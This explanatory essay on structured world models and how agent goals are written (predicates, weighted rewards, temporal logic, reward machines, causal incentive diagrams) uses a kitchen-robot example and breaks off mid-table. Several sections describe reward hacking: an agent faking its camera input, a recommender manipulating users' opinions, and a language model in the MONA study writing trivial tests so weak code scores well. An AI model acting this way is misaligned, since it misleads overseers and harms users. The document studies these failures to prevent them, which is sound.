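# Structured World Models and the Specification of Agent Goals

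## What is a structured world model, and what is it supposed to make easier?

An artificial agent takes in observations and chooses actions to carry out a task. Many agents, including robots and game-playing programs, contain a world model, which represents the state of the agent's environment and predicts the effects of its actions. In a structured world model, the state consists of explicit objects, relations or causal variables. The usual alternative is a long vector of unlabeled numbers that a neural network has learned to compute. Researchers who prefer structure hope it will make agents easier for people to inspect, correct and give goals to.

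Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds people using the term "world model" loosely, for predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and models that output actions along with predictions. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, defines a world model by its function, whatever its architecture. Its state must summarise more than the current observation, change over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflect the consequences of actions. A network that only captions photographs fails the last two conditions. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, note that a world model alone is not a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. Another component has to turn predictions into choices, and understanding the predictions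 does not mean understanding that component.

### A kitchen robot and its chain of parts

Suppose a robot is in front of a kitchen cabinet with three stacked drawers, and a drinking glass stands near the edge of the worktop above them. The user asks the robot to open the middle drawer without breaking the glass. Opening the drawer is a standard exercise in robotics. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) lists opening the middle drawer of a cabinet among the tasks of LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated manipulation problems. Adding the glass makes the request more like what people ask for in real kitchens, where most instructions come with conditions.

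The robot needs several components to turn a request into movement. Cameras and joint sensors provide an observation. Grounding translates this sensor data into the terms of the world model, for example by identifying a patch of pixels as the middle drawer and determining that it is shut. This produces an estimate of the state. A transition rule then predicts how each available action would change that state, and a goal specifies which states count as finished. A planner searches the predictions for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The motors carry out the first action, and the cameras provide a new observation.

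Real systems vary the chain. In some, a trained policy maps the situation directly to an action, without search. In others, a reward replaces the goal. The reward is a number that scores states or actions, and the system maximizes it as far as it can through training or planning. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, divide the chain similarly, into models for inference, transition, action and prediction, plus a utility function. They point out that each part must be learned or specified, so each can be wrong in its own way.

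### One scene, four models

Suppose first that the robot's state is an unlabelled latent vector. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes a planner whose encoder cuts each image into 256 patches and assigns 1,280 numbers to each. One image of a kitchen would become 327,680 numbers, and there is no reason to expect any single one of them to track the drawer. The user typically specifies a goal with a picture of the finished scene. The encoder turns this picture into numbers too, and the planner prefers the action sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to them. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) observes that such planners rank action sequences by this distance alone, while benchmarks judge success by physical quantities, such as whether the hand and the object are within a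 few centimetres of their targets.

A photograph of the kitchen with the middle drawer open also fixes where the glass stands, how the light falls and what is on the draining board, and all of these details affect the measured distance to the goal. There is no direct way to specify an open drawer and leave everything else free. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) explains that the encoder takes in the whole scene, so a target for a few coordinates cannot determine a latent state. It proposes a trained network that fills in the rest, mostly from the current scene. A scene can also look similar to the goal when much remains to be done. In one of Mylonas and Spyropoulos's test environments, a ball can appear close to its goal when a wall stands between them and the only route runs through a doorway.

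Now describe the same kitchen with objects and relations:

> closed(top drawer), closed(middle drawer), closed(bottom drawer), on(glass, worktop), intact(glass), empty(hand)

Each item is a predicate, a true-or-false statement about objects in the model. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, defines the symbolic state as the set of predicates that hold in the physical state, s = {p : p(ξ) = 1}, where ξ is everything physically true of the robot and its surroundings. The robot never has ξ, only an estimate of s based on sensor data. Many physical states share one symbolic state. For example, on(glass, worktop) is true wherever the glass stands on the worktop. Leaving out the exact position makes planning manageable, and does harm only when the omitted detail matters, such as when the glass is two centimetres from the edge.

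Actions in such a model have preconditions and effects. Pulling the middle drawer might require holding(middle handle) and closed(middle drawer); it adds open(middle drawer) and deletes closed(middle drawer). In the classical scheme that Quartey sets out, the predicted next state is

> next(s, A) = (s \ Del(A)) ∪ Add(A)

that is, the old facts minus those the action A deletes, plus those it adds. Everything else stays as it was. A goal can then be short. *LIBERO* (2023), the benchmark behind the drawer task, includes the expression (Open wooden_cabinet_1_top_region) in the goal of a neighbouring task. That is a goal predicate: when it is true, that part of the task counts as done, and the draining board does not come into it.

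A model's ontology is the set of kinds of object, property and relation that it can represent. The word came into computing from philosophy, and Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair*, trace its technical sense to Tom Gruber's 1993 definition, an explicit specification of a conceptualisation. A human designer can supply the ontology, but some networks learn to divide a scene into "slots", one per entity, though each slot is still a small, unnamed vector. *World Models* (2026), a survey, rates these object-centred models as more interpretable. It also notes that the number of pairwise interactions grows with the square of the number of objects, and that the method assumes the scene can be divided cleanly into objects. Kim expects trouble with clutter, fluids and deformable objects, which are common in kitchens.

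A causal graph of the scene uses arrows to show which variables affect others. Pull speed affects the drawer's position and how much the cabinet shakes. The shaking and the path of the robot's arm both affect whether the glass falls, and a fall can break it. The graph can be used to predict the effects of interventions, such as what would happen to the glass if the robot pulled more slowly than it ever has before. A list of objects doesn't provide such predictions, so Kim keeps object-centred and causal models apart. Kori and Russo warn that a common cause missing from the model may distort its conclusions. Suppose the people who recorded the training data pulled slowly only when the glass was thin, and the model has no variable for thinness. The recordings could then link slow pulls with broken glasses, and a planner relying on them would pull fast.

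Finally, the model can be a program:

```
def pull(state, drawer, speed):
    if state.holding == drawer.handle:
        drawer.open_cm = min(drawer.open_cm + 10, 40)
        if speed > 0.3 and state.glass.on == "worktop":
            state.glass.intact = False
    return state
```

Anyone who reads code can find and dispute the claim that pulls faster than 0.3 metres per second break the glass, and can change the number. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes code as attractive because people can interpret, edit and verify it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) orders representations from least to most formal, starting with free text, moving through structured records such as predicates, and ending with code. Language models produce free text easily, but it does little to enforce consistency.

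### Four benefits that come apart

People who argue for structured world models tend to promise "interpretability" or "transparency", which combines at least four claims. The first is that a person can inspect what the agent represents as true, for example by looking up closed(middle drawer). The second is that a person can audit those representations, or check whether they are right. The third is that a person can understand why the agent chose one action over another. The fourth is that a user can state a goal so that the agent pursues what the user had in mind.

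Inspection is the easiest of these and the one that demonstrations usually show. Suppose the robot's display reads on(glass, sideboard) while the glass is on the worktop. Inspection succeeds, because anyone reading the display can tell what the robot represents. The audit fails, but discovering that requires looking at the kitchen. For transition rules, the corresponding test is a replay check, which runs the model over recorded experience and compares its predictions with what happened. A model can pass on every recording and still be wrong about a pull speed that nobody recorded.

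Correct representations also do not explain choices. Even if every fact on the display is true, those facts do not show why the robot opened the bottom drawer first. They would be the same whether the bottom drawer blocked the arm's best approach, the planner ran out of time and took the best sequence it had found, or a learned policy made the choice using the readable state as only one of its inputs.

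An intelligible decision can also serve the wrong goal, for example if the user meant the middle drawer of the cabinet by the window. Quartey points out that a task specification, a precise statement of which outcomes or courses of events are acceptable, can pass logical checks and still refer to the wrong object. A plan that is correct by construction is correct only relative to its specification, grounding and action model, which may not match the user's intent or the actual kitchen. Conversely, a user can correctly write the goal open(middle drawer) for a robot that cannot tell an open drawer from a shut one.

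A structured world model can still make failures easier to diagnose. Wang and colleagues describe a predicted scene in which a plate ends up near the stove but outside the required region. A typed record identifies the unmet condition, in_region(plate, stove_front), so that someone can work on fixing it, whereas a single score does not show what is wrong. But the record depends on the underlying vocabulary and grounding.

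### Where the chain can break

Grounding is the step most vulnerable to error. Cameras miss glass because it is transparent, and most symbolic planners treat any fact absent from the state as false, so they treat a glass that the detector missed as nonexistent. Quartey cautions that failing to detect an object is not evidence of its absence. Grounding also tends to discard uncertainty. According to *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), systems that put a vision-language model into the planning loop typically commit to one of its answers instead of carrying several possible states forward. If the model is 60 per cent confident that a drawer is shut, the planner receives "shut" as a fact. The problem is worse if a learned detector, a network trained to judge from images whether the drawer is open, also supplies the reward,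 because the agent can then score well by fooling it. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring high on the reward as written without doing what its designers wanted.

A missing category is harder to notice, because every statement in the model can still be true. If the ontology has drawers, handles and worktops but no glasses, the inspector will read an accurate list that omits the important object. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) treats such gaps as inevitable outside closed settings, including missing information about objects' locations, their attributes and the effects of actions on particular objects.

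The transition rule can be wrong even when every category is present. The pull action above adds one fact about the drawer and deletes another. By rule, everything else stays the same, so intact(glass) remains true after any pull, however violent. The model therefore implies that pulling never breaks glasses, although nobody wrote that explicitly, and a planner that relies on the model will treat violent pulls as safe.

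The goal open(middle drawer) captures only one of the request's two halves. Adding on(glass, worktop) as a condition on the final state doesn't fully capture the other, because the robot could still knock the glass to the floor and put it back cracked. Even for the first half, someone has to decide how many centimetres count as open.

Finally, the search can make a planner's choice hard to explain, even when a person can read every state it passed through and every rule it applied. A planner may compare thousands of action sequences before it chooses one that reaches over the glass. The reason for the choice lies in that comparison, which no person will read through. If a trained network determined which branches to drop, part of the reason is in that network's weights.

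### The hope and the worry

*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (Thane Ruthenis, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to build a powerful, readable world model with no agent on top and let people take knowledge from it directly. Ruthenis starts from the observation that people understand complex things in steps small enough for working memory, such as a body through its organs and cells, or a codebase through its functions. Ruthenis infers that the world divides into such steps, and that a strong enough compression of data would recover them, provided it measures description length in a language people already read, such as Python. A reader could then trace any unfamiliar term back through its definitions to familiar ones. Quartey's proposal is more modest and closer to working robots. Learned components handle perception and movement, and explicit structure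 is added where their outputs feed the planner, so that a person can examine the robot's interpretation of a request separately from the plan. Commenters on Ruthenis's post doubted the more ambitious proposal. One replied that some Python programs are very hard to understand, and not only because of their length. Another guessed, "with huge uncertainty", that a readable model would be about four generations behind in capability, so that a readable GPT-10 would be about as useful as a GPT-6.

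The worry is that readable names make a structured model look easier to interpret than it is. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, by John Wentworth, uses a textbook causal graph as an example, in which season affects rain and sprinkler use, and both wet the pavement. The mathematics doesn't use those names, so the same graph could describe room temperature, exercise and sleep, and replacing the names with random strings would leave the model's content unchanged. Interpreting a system means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, and Wentworth argues that checking whether a node labelled "tree" robustly tracks trees is the same problem as checking whether a neuron does. The kitchen robot's planner would likewise produce the same plan if "glass" read "object 7". The predicate intact(glass) refers to the glass because of its grounding,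 which sets it to true or false, so a goal written with that predicate inherits any errors in the grounding.

Several people who replied to Wentworth accept the point but dispute how much it matters. One compares the number of unlabelled parameters that two models need for the same problem. If one needs five and the other 5,000, the first is easier to understand, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, in practice nobody can read either. Another argues that structure limits the computation that can happen inside a system, which leaves less to inspect. A researcher in probabilistic programming offered the Unity game engine and an epidemic simulator as examples of large symbolic models that are useful and still far more readable than neural networks. Both are strong examples, but people built those systems and chose the names in them, whereas an agent that learns its own categories from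 data has no author who can explain what they mean.

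## How is a goal written over objects and relations?

If a robot's state is a list of predicates, a user can write its goal in the same vocabulary. The shortest goal is a single predicate. Longer goals attach weights to several predicates, specify the order of events, or are small automata that output reward as events occur.

### Predicates and prices

The simplest goal for the kitchen robot is open(middle drawer). Adding the other half of the request gives

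> open(middle drawer) ∧ intact(glass)

where ∧ means "and". A robot that cracks the glass and puts it back now fails. Broken glass doesn't mend, so checking it once at the end is enough. That would not work for damage the robot can undo: if it spills water and wipes it up, the final state is dry.

A goal predicate also treats all failures alike. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a standard grid world that has a goal square and a fire. The task "reach the goal" does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. Likewise, if the kitchen drawer is jammed, the formula above is false whatever the robot does, so it gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking the glass.

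A weighted sum can rank the failures. Count a true predicate as 1 and a false one as 0, and let

> reward = 10 · open(middle drawer) − w · broken(glass) − extra minutes

Suppose a fast plan opens the drawer but breaks the glass with probability 0.2, while a careful plan takes one minute longer and never breaks it. If w is the penalty for breaking the glass, the fast plan scores 10 − 0.2w on average and the careful plan scores 9, so the careful plan is better only if w exceeds 5. At w = 4 the robot chooses the fast plan, which averages 9.2, but at w = 6 the fast plan averages only 8.8, so the robot chooses the careful one.

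A designer might try several values, see good behaviour at w = 6 and stop there. Setting w = 6 makes a glass worth six minutes. In another kitchen, where a fast pull breaks the glass with probability 0.1, the fast plan earns 9.4 and the same robot pulls fast. This is correct if the glass is worth six minutes to the user, but few users could say whether it is. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, argue that rewards work best when every outcome has a value in one unit, such as money or energy. They doubt that anyone can assign a meaningful value to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

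The alternative is a hard constraint, where the robot opens the drawer as quickly as possible but uses only plans that break the glass with probability at most, say, 0.05. This rules out the fast plan however much time it saves. The user no longer has to put a value on the glass but does have to choose a probability. A limit of zero is rarely practical, because any movement near the glass carries some risk, so the robot might have to stand still. Any other limit leads to odd choices near the boundary. The robot would take an extra hour to reduce the risk from 0.051 to 0.049, but no extra time to reduce it further.

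### What a sum of rewards cannot express

Sometimes no penalty, whatever its size, produces the behaviour the user wants. Littman and colleagues give an example with two routes to a goal. The first always bumps a table once. The second usually avoids the table, but with probability p the robot gets stuck against it forever. The user wants the best chance of reaching the goal without touching the table. That chance is zero on the first route and 1 − p on the second.

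The robot earns 1 at the goal and loses r for every step in contact with the table. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, a standard device called discounting. The first route is worth 0.8 − r. Being wedged for ever costs r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r, so the second route is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. The second route wins when

> r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p

If p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 is enough. If p is 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works, and a larger penalty makes the second route score worse. The sum counts time spent touching the table, whereas the user cares about whether the robot touches it at all.

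Abel and colleagues study such limits in general for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In their account, a task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, they prove that some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward. One example is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks.

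Suppose a kitchen robot must open the top drawer and then the bottom one, using a different hand for each, and the state does not record which hand opened the top drawer. Left-then-right and right-then-left are equally good. If the reward makes both optimal, then either hand is an optimal choice at each drawer. Using the left hand twice is therefore also optimal, even though it violates the task.

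Abel and colleagues found tasks with no suitable reward in nearly every setting they tried. Each task was a random set of acceptable policies in a small environment, typically with four states and three actions. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward in polynomial time if one exists, and otherwise reports that none does. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them. So a designer may need to know which kitchen the robot will work in before writing its reward.

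*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment, and that one of the counterexamples involves two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. The two-handed task is a more serious case, but adding one fact to the state, which hand was used on the top drawer, solves it. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) keeps several rewards separate instead of adding them up. It proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward characterises it, but gives no procedure for checking whether a particular reward does.

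### Always, eventually, until

Linear temporal logic is a language for describing whole courses of events. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The kitchen request could become either of these:

> eventually open(middle drawer) ∧ always intact(glass)
>
> intact(glass) until open(middle drawer)

They look almost the same, but the second allows the robot to break the glass once the drawer is open. The first still allows the drawer to open and roll shut again, since that satisfies "eventually open". If the drawer has to stay open, the formula needs "eventually always open(middle drawer)".

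A formula is true or false of a complete course of events, and the agent tries to maximize the probability that it is true. For the two routes past the table, the formula "no contact until the goal" has probability zero on the first route and 1 − p on the second. The agent therefore prefers the second route for any p below 1, and the designer doesn't have to tune a penalty.

Such goals cause problems when an agent has to learn how its environment behaves. Suppose one grip never drops a glass, and another drops it with a probability of one in a million at each one-second step. Over an unlimited future, the first grip satisfies "always intact(glass)" with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, yet no fixed number of trials can reliably tell them apart. Littman and colleagues conclude that the logic is too sensitive to small differences in probability for learning, and propose a version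 in which each operator has a small chance of expiring at every step. If "always" has a one in ten chance of expiring at each step, the worse grip satisfies the formula with a probability of about 0.99999. A small error in the learned model then produces only a small error in the objective, but the designer has to choose how long "always" should last.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a form of goal that combines memory with numerical rewards. A reward machine is a finite automaton that runs alongside the agent. At each step it receives the listed predicates that are currently true, moves to its next state and outputs a reward. In the paper's running example, a robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering coffee to an office. If the robot breaks a decoration by stepping on it, the episode ends with no reward.

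The kitchen request needs only one working state, "drawer not yet open". The machine pays 1 and stops if the drawer opens while the glass is intact, and pays nothing and stops if the glass breaks. Memory becomes necessary if the user also wants the drawer shut afterwards, because the kitchen then looks the same at the end as at the beginning. A second state records that the drawer has been open:

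| Machine state | What happens | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet opened | Drawer opens, glass intact | Opened | 0 |
| Not yet opened | Glass breaks | Stop | 0 |
| Opened | Drawer shuts, glass intact | Stop | 1 |
| Opened | Glass breaks | Stop | 0 |

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state and gives zero reward. Replacing the zeros in the breakage rows with −w would restore the penalty for the broken glass, but the robot would receive it once, when the glass breaks, instead of at every step afterwards. The robot chooses its actions based on the states of both the kitchen and the machine. In that combined state space the reward is Markov again, so standard learning algorithms work. A machine that records which hand opened the top drawer would solve the two-handed task in the same way.

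Making the goal explicit can also speed up learning. After each action, the algorithm can work out the reward the machine would have given in each of its states, and learn from all of these cases. For example, a robot that wanders into the office before finding any coffee still learns how to get there.

But a reward machine's memory is finite. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that reward machines can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. A machine can stop the robot after three attempts at the drawer, using one state per attempt, but it can't count attempts without limit.

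Any Markov reward is a reward machine with one state, so reward machines are strictly more expressive than weighted sums. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing objectives and proves that reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other cannot. A temporal logic formula is only true or false, so it can't express a trade-off between minutes and glasses. A machine with discounted rewards gives less reward when a drawer opens later, so it can't express the goal that the drawer eventually opens, no matter when. Some of the 17 can express everything that reward machines or temporal logic can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no current method can optimise these in general.

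### Rewarding the image or the drawer

All of these goals refer to the drawer, but a robot has only camera images and other sensor data. If its reward depends directly on the image, the robot can get the reward by holding a photograph of an open drawer in front of the camera.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) begins with a formal version of this trick, Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. Suppose the agent earns 0.7 per step on average by ignoring the box and 1 by using it, and let P be its estimate of the probability that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.7P + (1 − P). The agent therefore prefers to use the box once P exceeds about 0.77, and exploration can raise P that high.

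Hibbard's remedy has two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then computes utility from the state of that model:

> u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Here h is the history of observations and actions, q is the inferred model, and the sum runs over the possible hidden histories z. If the goal is open(middle drawer), the utility is the model's probability that the drawer is open. The model also includes the robot's own actions, so if the robot puts a photograph of an open drawer in front of the lens, the model predicts an image of an open drawer whether or not the drawer is open. The image is then no longer evidence, and a robot that was 5 per cent confident that the drawer was open is still 5 per cent confident after seeing it.

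Designers had already defined utility over hand-programmed models, but Hibbard presents the idea as new for agents that learn their models. In the main worked example, an agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches a hidden variable, which it must infer from two variables it can observe. At each step, the environment has a 1 per cent chance of departing from its usual pattern. If the agent faked its observations, it would lose track of the pattern and guess less accurately, so it chooses not to.

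The example favours the proposal, because the agent gets its utility by knowing the hidden variable. Hibbard gives examples but no general proof, and concedes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep looking. The goal also has to match something in the learned model. If nothing in the model corresponds to a drawer, the agent fails or keeps searching. A robot can also produce a false belief without a photograph, by arranging the kitchen itself so that a learned detector misreads it.

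### When the machine misreads events

The inference can also go wrong without any trickery. Most early work on reward machines assumed a perfect labelling function, the component that gives the machine the truth value of each predicate. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its simplest example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite.

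The first of three methods compared for tracking the machine's state accepts the detector's best guess. The detector gives a nearby cell a 0.6 probability of containing gold when it actually contains pyrite, so the robot often digs there and goes straight to the depot.

The second method keeps a probability for each machine state, but treats every reading as independent evidence. If the detector gives gold a probability of 0.3 at a cell, the robot's confidence that it has gold rises to 1 − 0.7^k after k digs, which is 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten. But the cell contains either gold or pyrite, so every dig has the same result and the confidence should stay at 0.3. In the experiment, the robots repeatedly dug at the same cell. In another test, a cleaning robot often stayed in the foyer without entering the kitchen. There was a small chance that each chore needed no work, and the method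 compounded that chance at every step until the robot was confident that the kitchen was clean.

The third method trains a network to predict the machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings share their errors. In every environment it performed about as well as an agent that could see the true events, while agents without a reward machine made little progress. But the network works for only one machine, and except in the gold-mining example, Li and colleagues trained it on 2,000 episodes labelled with the machine's true state. The agents also received true rewards during training, so the robot in the foyer was mistaken about its progress but was not rewarded for the mistake.

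Later work automates more of this process. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models (large pretrained networks) to turn a task description into a reward machine. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) learns to recognise the machine's predicates from limited data. Parac and Ardon (2026) observe in *RM-VLM* that *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* needs manual labels, and that *ARM-FM* builds its labelling function from the environment's source code, which a real kitchen does not have.

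In Parac and Ardon's own system, a language model writes the machine and a vision-language model judges from images which predicates are true. The machine can include physical preconditions that the user never mentioned, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so a false report of "drawer open" cannot take the machine straight to success. The system had higher success rates than other rewards based on vision-language models in all three test domains (grid navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in 3D). It still needs some true labels to estimate how often the vision model errs on each predicate. Its update rule also treats errors in successive images as independent, so a reflection that looks like an open drawer in every frame could mislead it much as repeated digging misled the gold miner.

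Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, go further by learning the reward machine itself from unreliable event reports. The agent's reward is the rise in its belief that it has succeeded, minus the rise in its belief that it has failed. If the first belief goes from 0.1 to 0.7 and the second from 0 to 0.2, the reward is 0.4. When these beliefs disagree too often with how episodes end, the system learns a new machine. The system performed about as well as handwritten machines in a grid-based office and a world of moving balls, and better than recurrent networks, which have to build their own memory of events. However, it relies on the environment to report correctly whether each episode ended in success, and a home robot would have to work that out for itself.

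### What the author did not mention

Even with a correct formula and a perfect detector, the robot is free to do anything the formula omits. Leaving a predicate out of a weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If scraping the cabinet saves half a minute, the sum for the kitchen task favours scraping it. In temporal logic, any outcome that no formula mentions is permitted. A reward machine receives only the predicates on its list, so a plate that falls and breaks has no effect on it unless breakage is listed. In all three, how the drawer came to be open doesn't matter unless the author adds a condition about causes.

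A goal photograph has the opposite fault of specifying too much. The formula is much easier to correct once somebody notices an omission, because adding intact(plate) takes a few seconds. Noticing is harder, because nothing in the formula refers to plates. A reviewer can ask whether the user would mind a change in each predicate in the robot's ontology, which is impossible with unlabelled numbers. That review would catch the missing plate condition if the ontology contains plates, but would miss the scraped cabinet if the ontology has no predicate for scratches.

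## What do causal variables add to a goal?

The same predicates are true afterwards whether the kitchen robot breaks the glass or a cat knocks it off the worktop while the robot is working, but most users would blame the robot only if it broke the glass itself. A goal can reflect this difference if the world model contains causal variables, because the agent can then work out what its own action changed.

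### Interventions and counterfactuals

Suppose the robot's model has a variable for pull speed and another for how steadily the glass stands, which the robot cannot see. In 10 per cent of kitchens any pull breaks the glass, in 20 per cent only a fast pull does, and in 70 per cent the glass survives even a fast pull. A model like this, with an equation for each variable and probabilities for the unseen factors, is a structural causal model.

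An intervention sets a variable directly and overrides whatever normally determines it. Under do(speed = fast) the glass breaks with probability 0.3, and under do(speed = slow) with probability 0.1. The breakage rate in recordings of past slow pulls could differ from 0.1 because of a hidden common cause of speed and breakage, such as the thinness of the glass.

A counterfactual starts from something that has already happened. Suppose the robot pulled fast, the glass broke, and we want to know whether a slow pull would have prevented it. The breakage rules out the 70 per cent of kitchens where the glass was safe. In two thirds of the rest, only a fast pull breaks the glass, so the probability that a slow pull would have prevented the breakage is 2/3. The calculation uses the outcome to update the probabilities for the unseen factor, then changes the speed and runs the equations again.

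### What does the agent have a reason to control?

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to predict what an agent will try to affect. A decision node represents the agent's choice, a utility node represents what the agent maximizes, and chance nodes represent all other variables. Arrows show direct influence, and an arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent observes that variable before choosing.

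One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but they don't want the system to make users more predictable by changing their opinions. The arrows are roughly these:

> original opinions → model of opinions → posts
>
> original opinions → influenced opinions
>
> posts → influenced opinions → clicks
>
> posts → clicks

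The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is clicks. In the causal graph, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Original opinions affect clicks, but the system cannot control them because no arrows lead to them from posts. It cannot control the model of opinions for the same reason. Influenced opinions lie on the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks, so the system may have a reason to change them.

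The formal definition behind the test uses a counterfactual in which X responds as if the agent had chosen some action d, while everything else follows the agent's actual choice. If this changes expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has an incentive to control X. Everitt and colleagues prove that without a path there is no incentive, whatever numbers are attached to the graph, and that with a path some set of numbers produces one. A path therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or whether it exists in a particular system.

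Their remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the reward. But if the model has learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions no longer concern the original user, and the changed opinions affect the reward again. The kitchen robot with the photograph has the same problem, because its movements affect its reward through the camera image.

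A companion test finds variables to which every optimal policy must respond. It first deletes the arrows from observations that cannot improve the decision, then checks for a path from the variable to the decision. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school, and race affects which school they attended. The predictor has an incentive to respond to race even though race is not one of its inputs. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive, but presumably makes the predictions less accurate.

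*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the control test to language model training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a reason to control every later state and reward. MONA scores each action immediately, including an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the agent has no incentive to set up rewards for future steps. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and scored well with code that did badly on better tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was much better. The agent still has an incentive to fool the overseer about the current step, and it can't learn good strategies that no overseer would foresee. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time.

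Other recent work uses the diagrams more loosely. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) puts them into the prompts of language-model agents, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that the analysis is descriptive, because it derives incentives from a given graph. That paper instead installs incentives in a running agent and measures whether its behaviour changes.

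### Scoring an action with one route closed

Sometimes nobody can say what value a variable ought to have. Few designers would want to write down which political opinions a recommender should encourage. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a variable delicate if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their proposal leaves the delicate variable out of the reward and scores each action as if it could not affect that variable:

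> score(a) = expected reward if the agent does a, but the delicate variable takes the value it would have had under a default action

Take three variables: posts, the user's mood and clicks. Posts affect mood, and both affect clicks. The probability of a click is:

| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Varied posts | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Inflammatory posts | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Varied posts leave the user calm, while inflammatory posts make the user angry with probability 0.8. An ordinary agent expects a score of 0.30 from varied posts and 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.52 from inflammatory ones, so it chooses inflammatory posts. If varied posts are the default and mood is the delicate variable, the agent instead scores both kinds of post using the user's natural mood, which is calm. Varied posts still score 0.30, but inflammatory posts score only 0.20, so the agent chooses varied posts. The score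 for inflammatory posts falls by 0.32, which is the amount they gained by changing the user's mood.

If the user is already angry about something else, and varied posts would not calm them, the natural mood is angry. Inflammatory posts then score 0.60 against 0.10, so the agent shows them. The objective removes the incentive to cause anger, but the agent can still exploit anger it didn't cause. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round has a reward of 1. A short path has a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent takes the long way unless the person has ended up in the river for some other reason, when it takes the short path.

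Designers can estimate the natural value by simulating a trusted default policy, writing a rule for how the variable usually changes, or freezing the variable at its current value. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried all three in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, as it did even with random recommendations, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

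The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely damage it. A glass near the edge of a worktop is not stable. If the kitchen robot treated the glass as delicate, it would score every pull as if the glass had stayed in its natural, intact state, so the risk of damaging the glass would not limit how fast it pulled. The robot's goal should instead include a penalty for damage it causes to the glass.

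### Counting the harm an action causes

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define such a penalty, and introduce it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The recovery rate is 80 per cent for both. To compare individual patients with and without treatment, the model assumes that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have survived untreated:

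| | Recover | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
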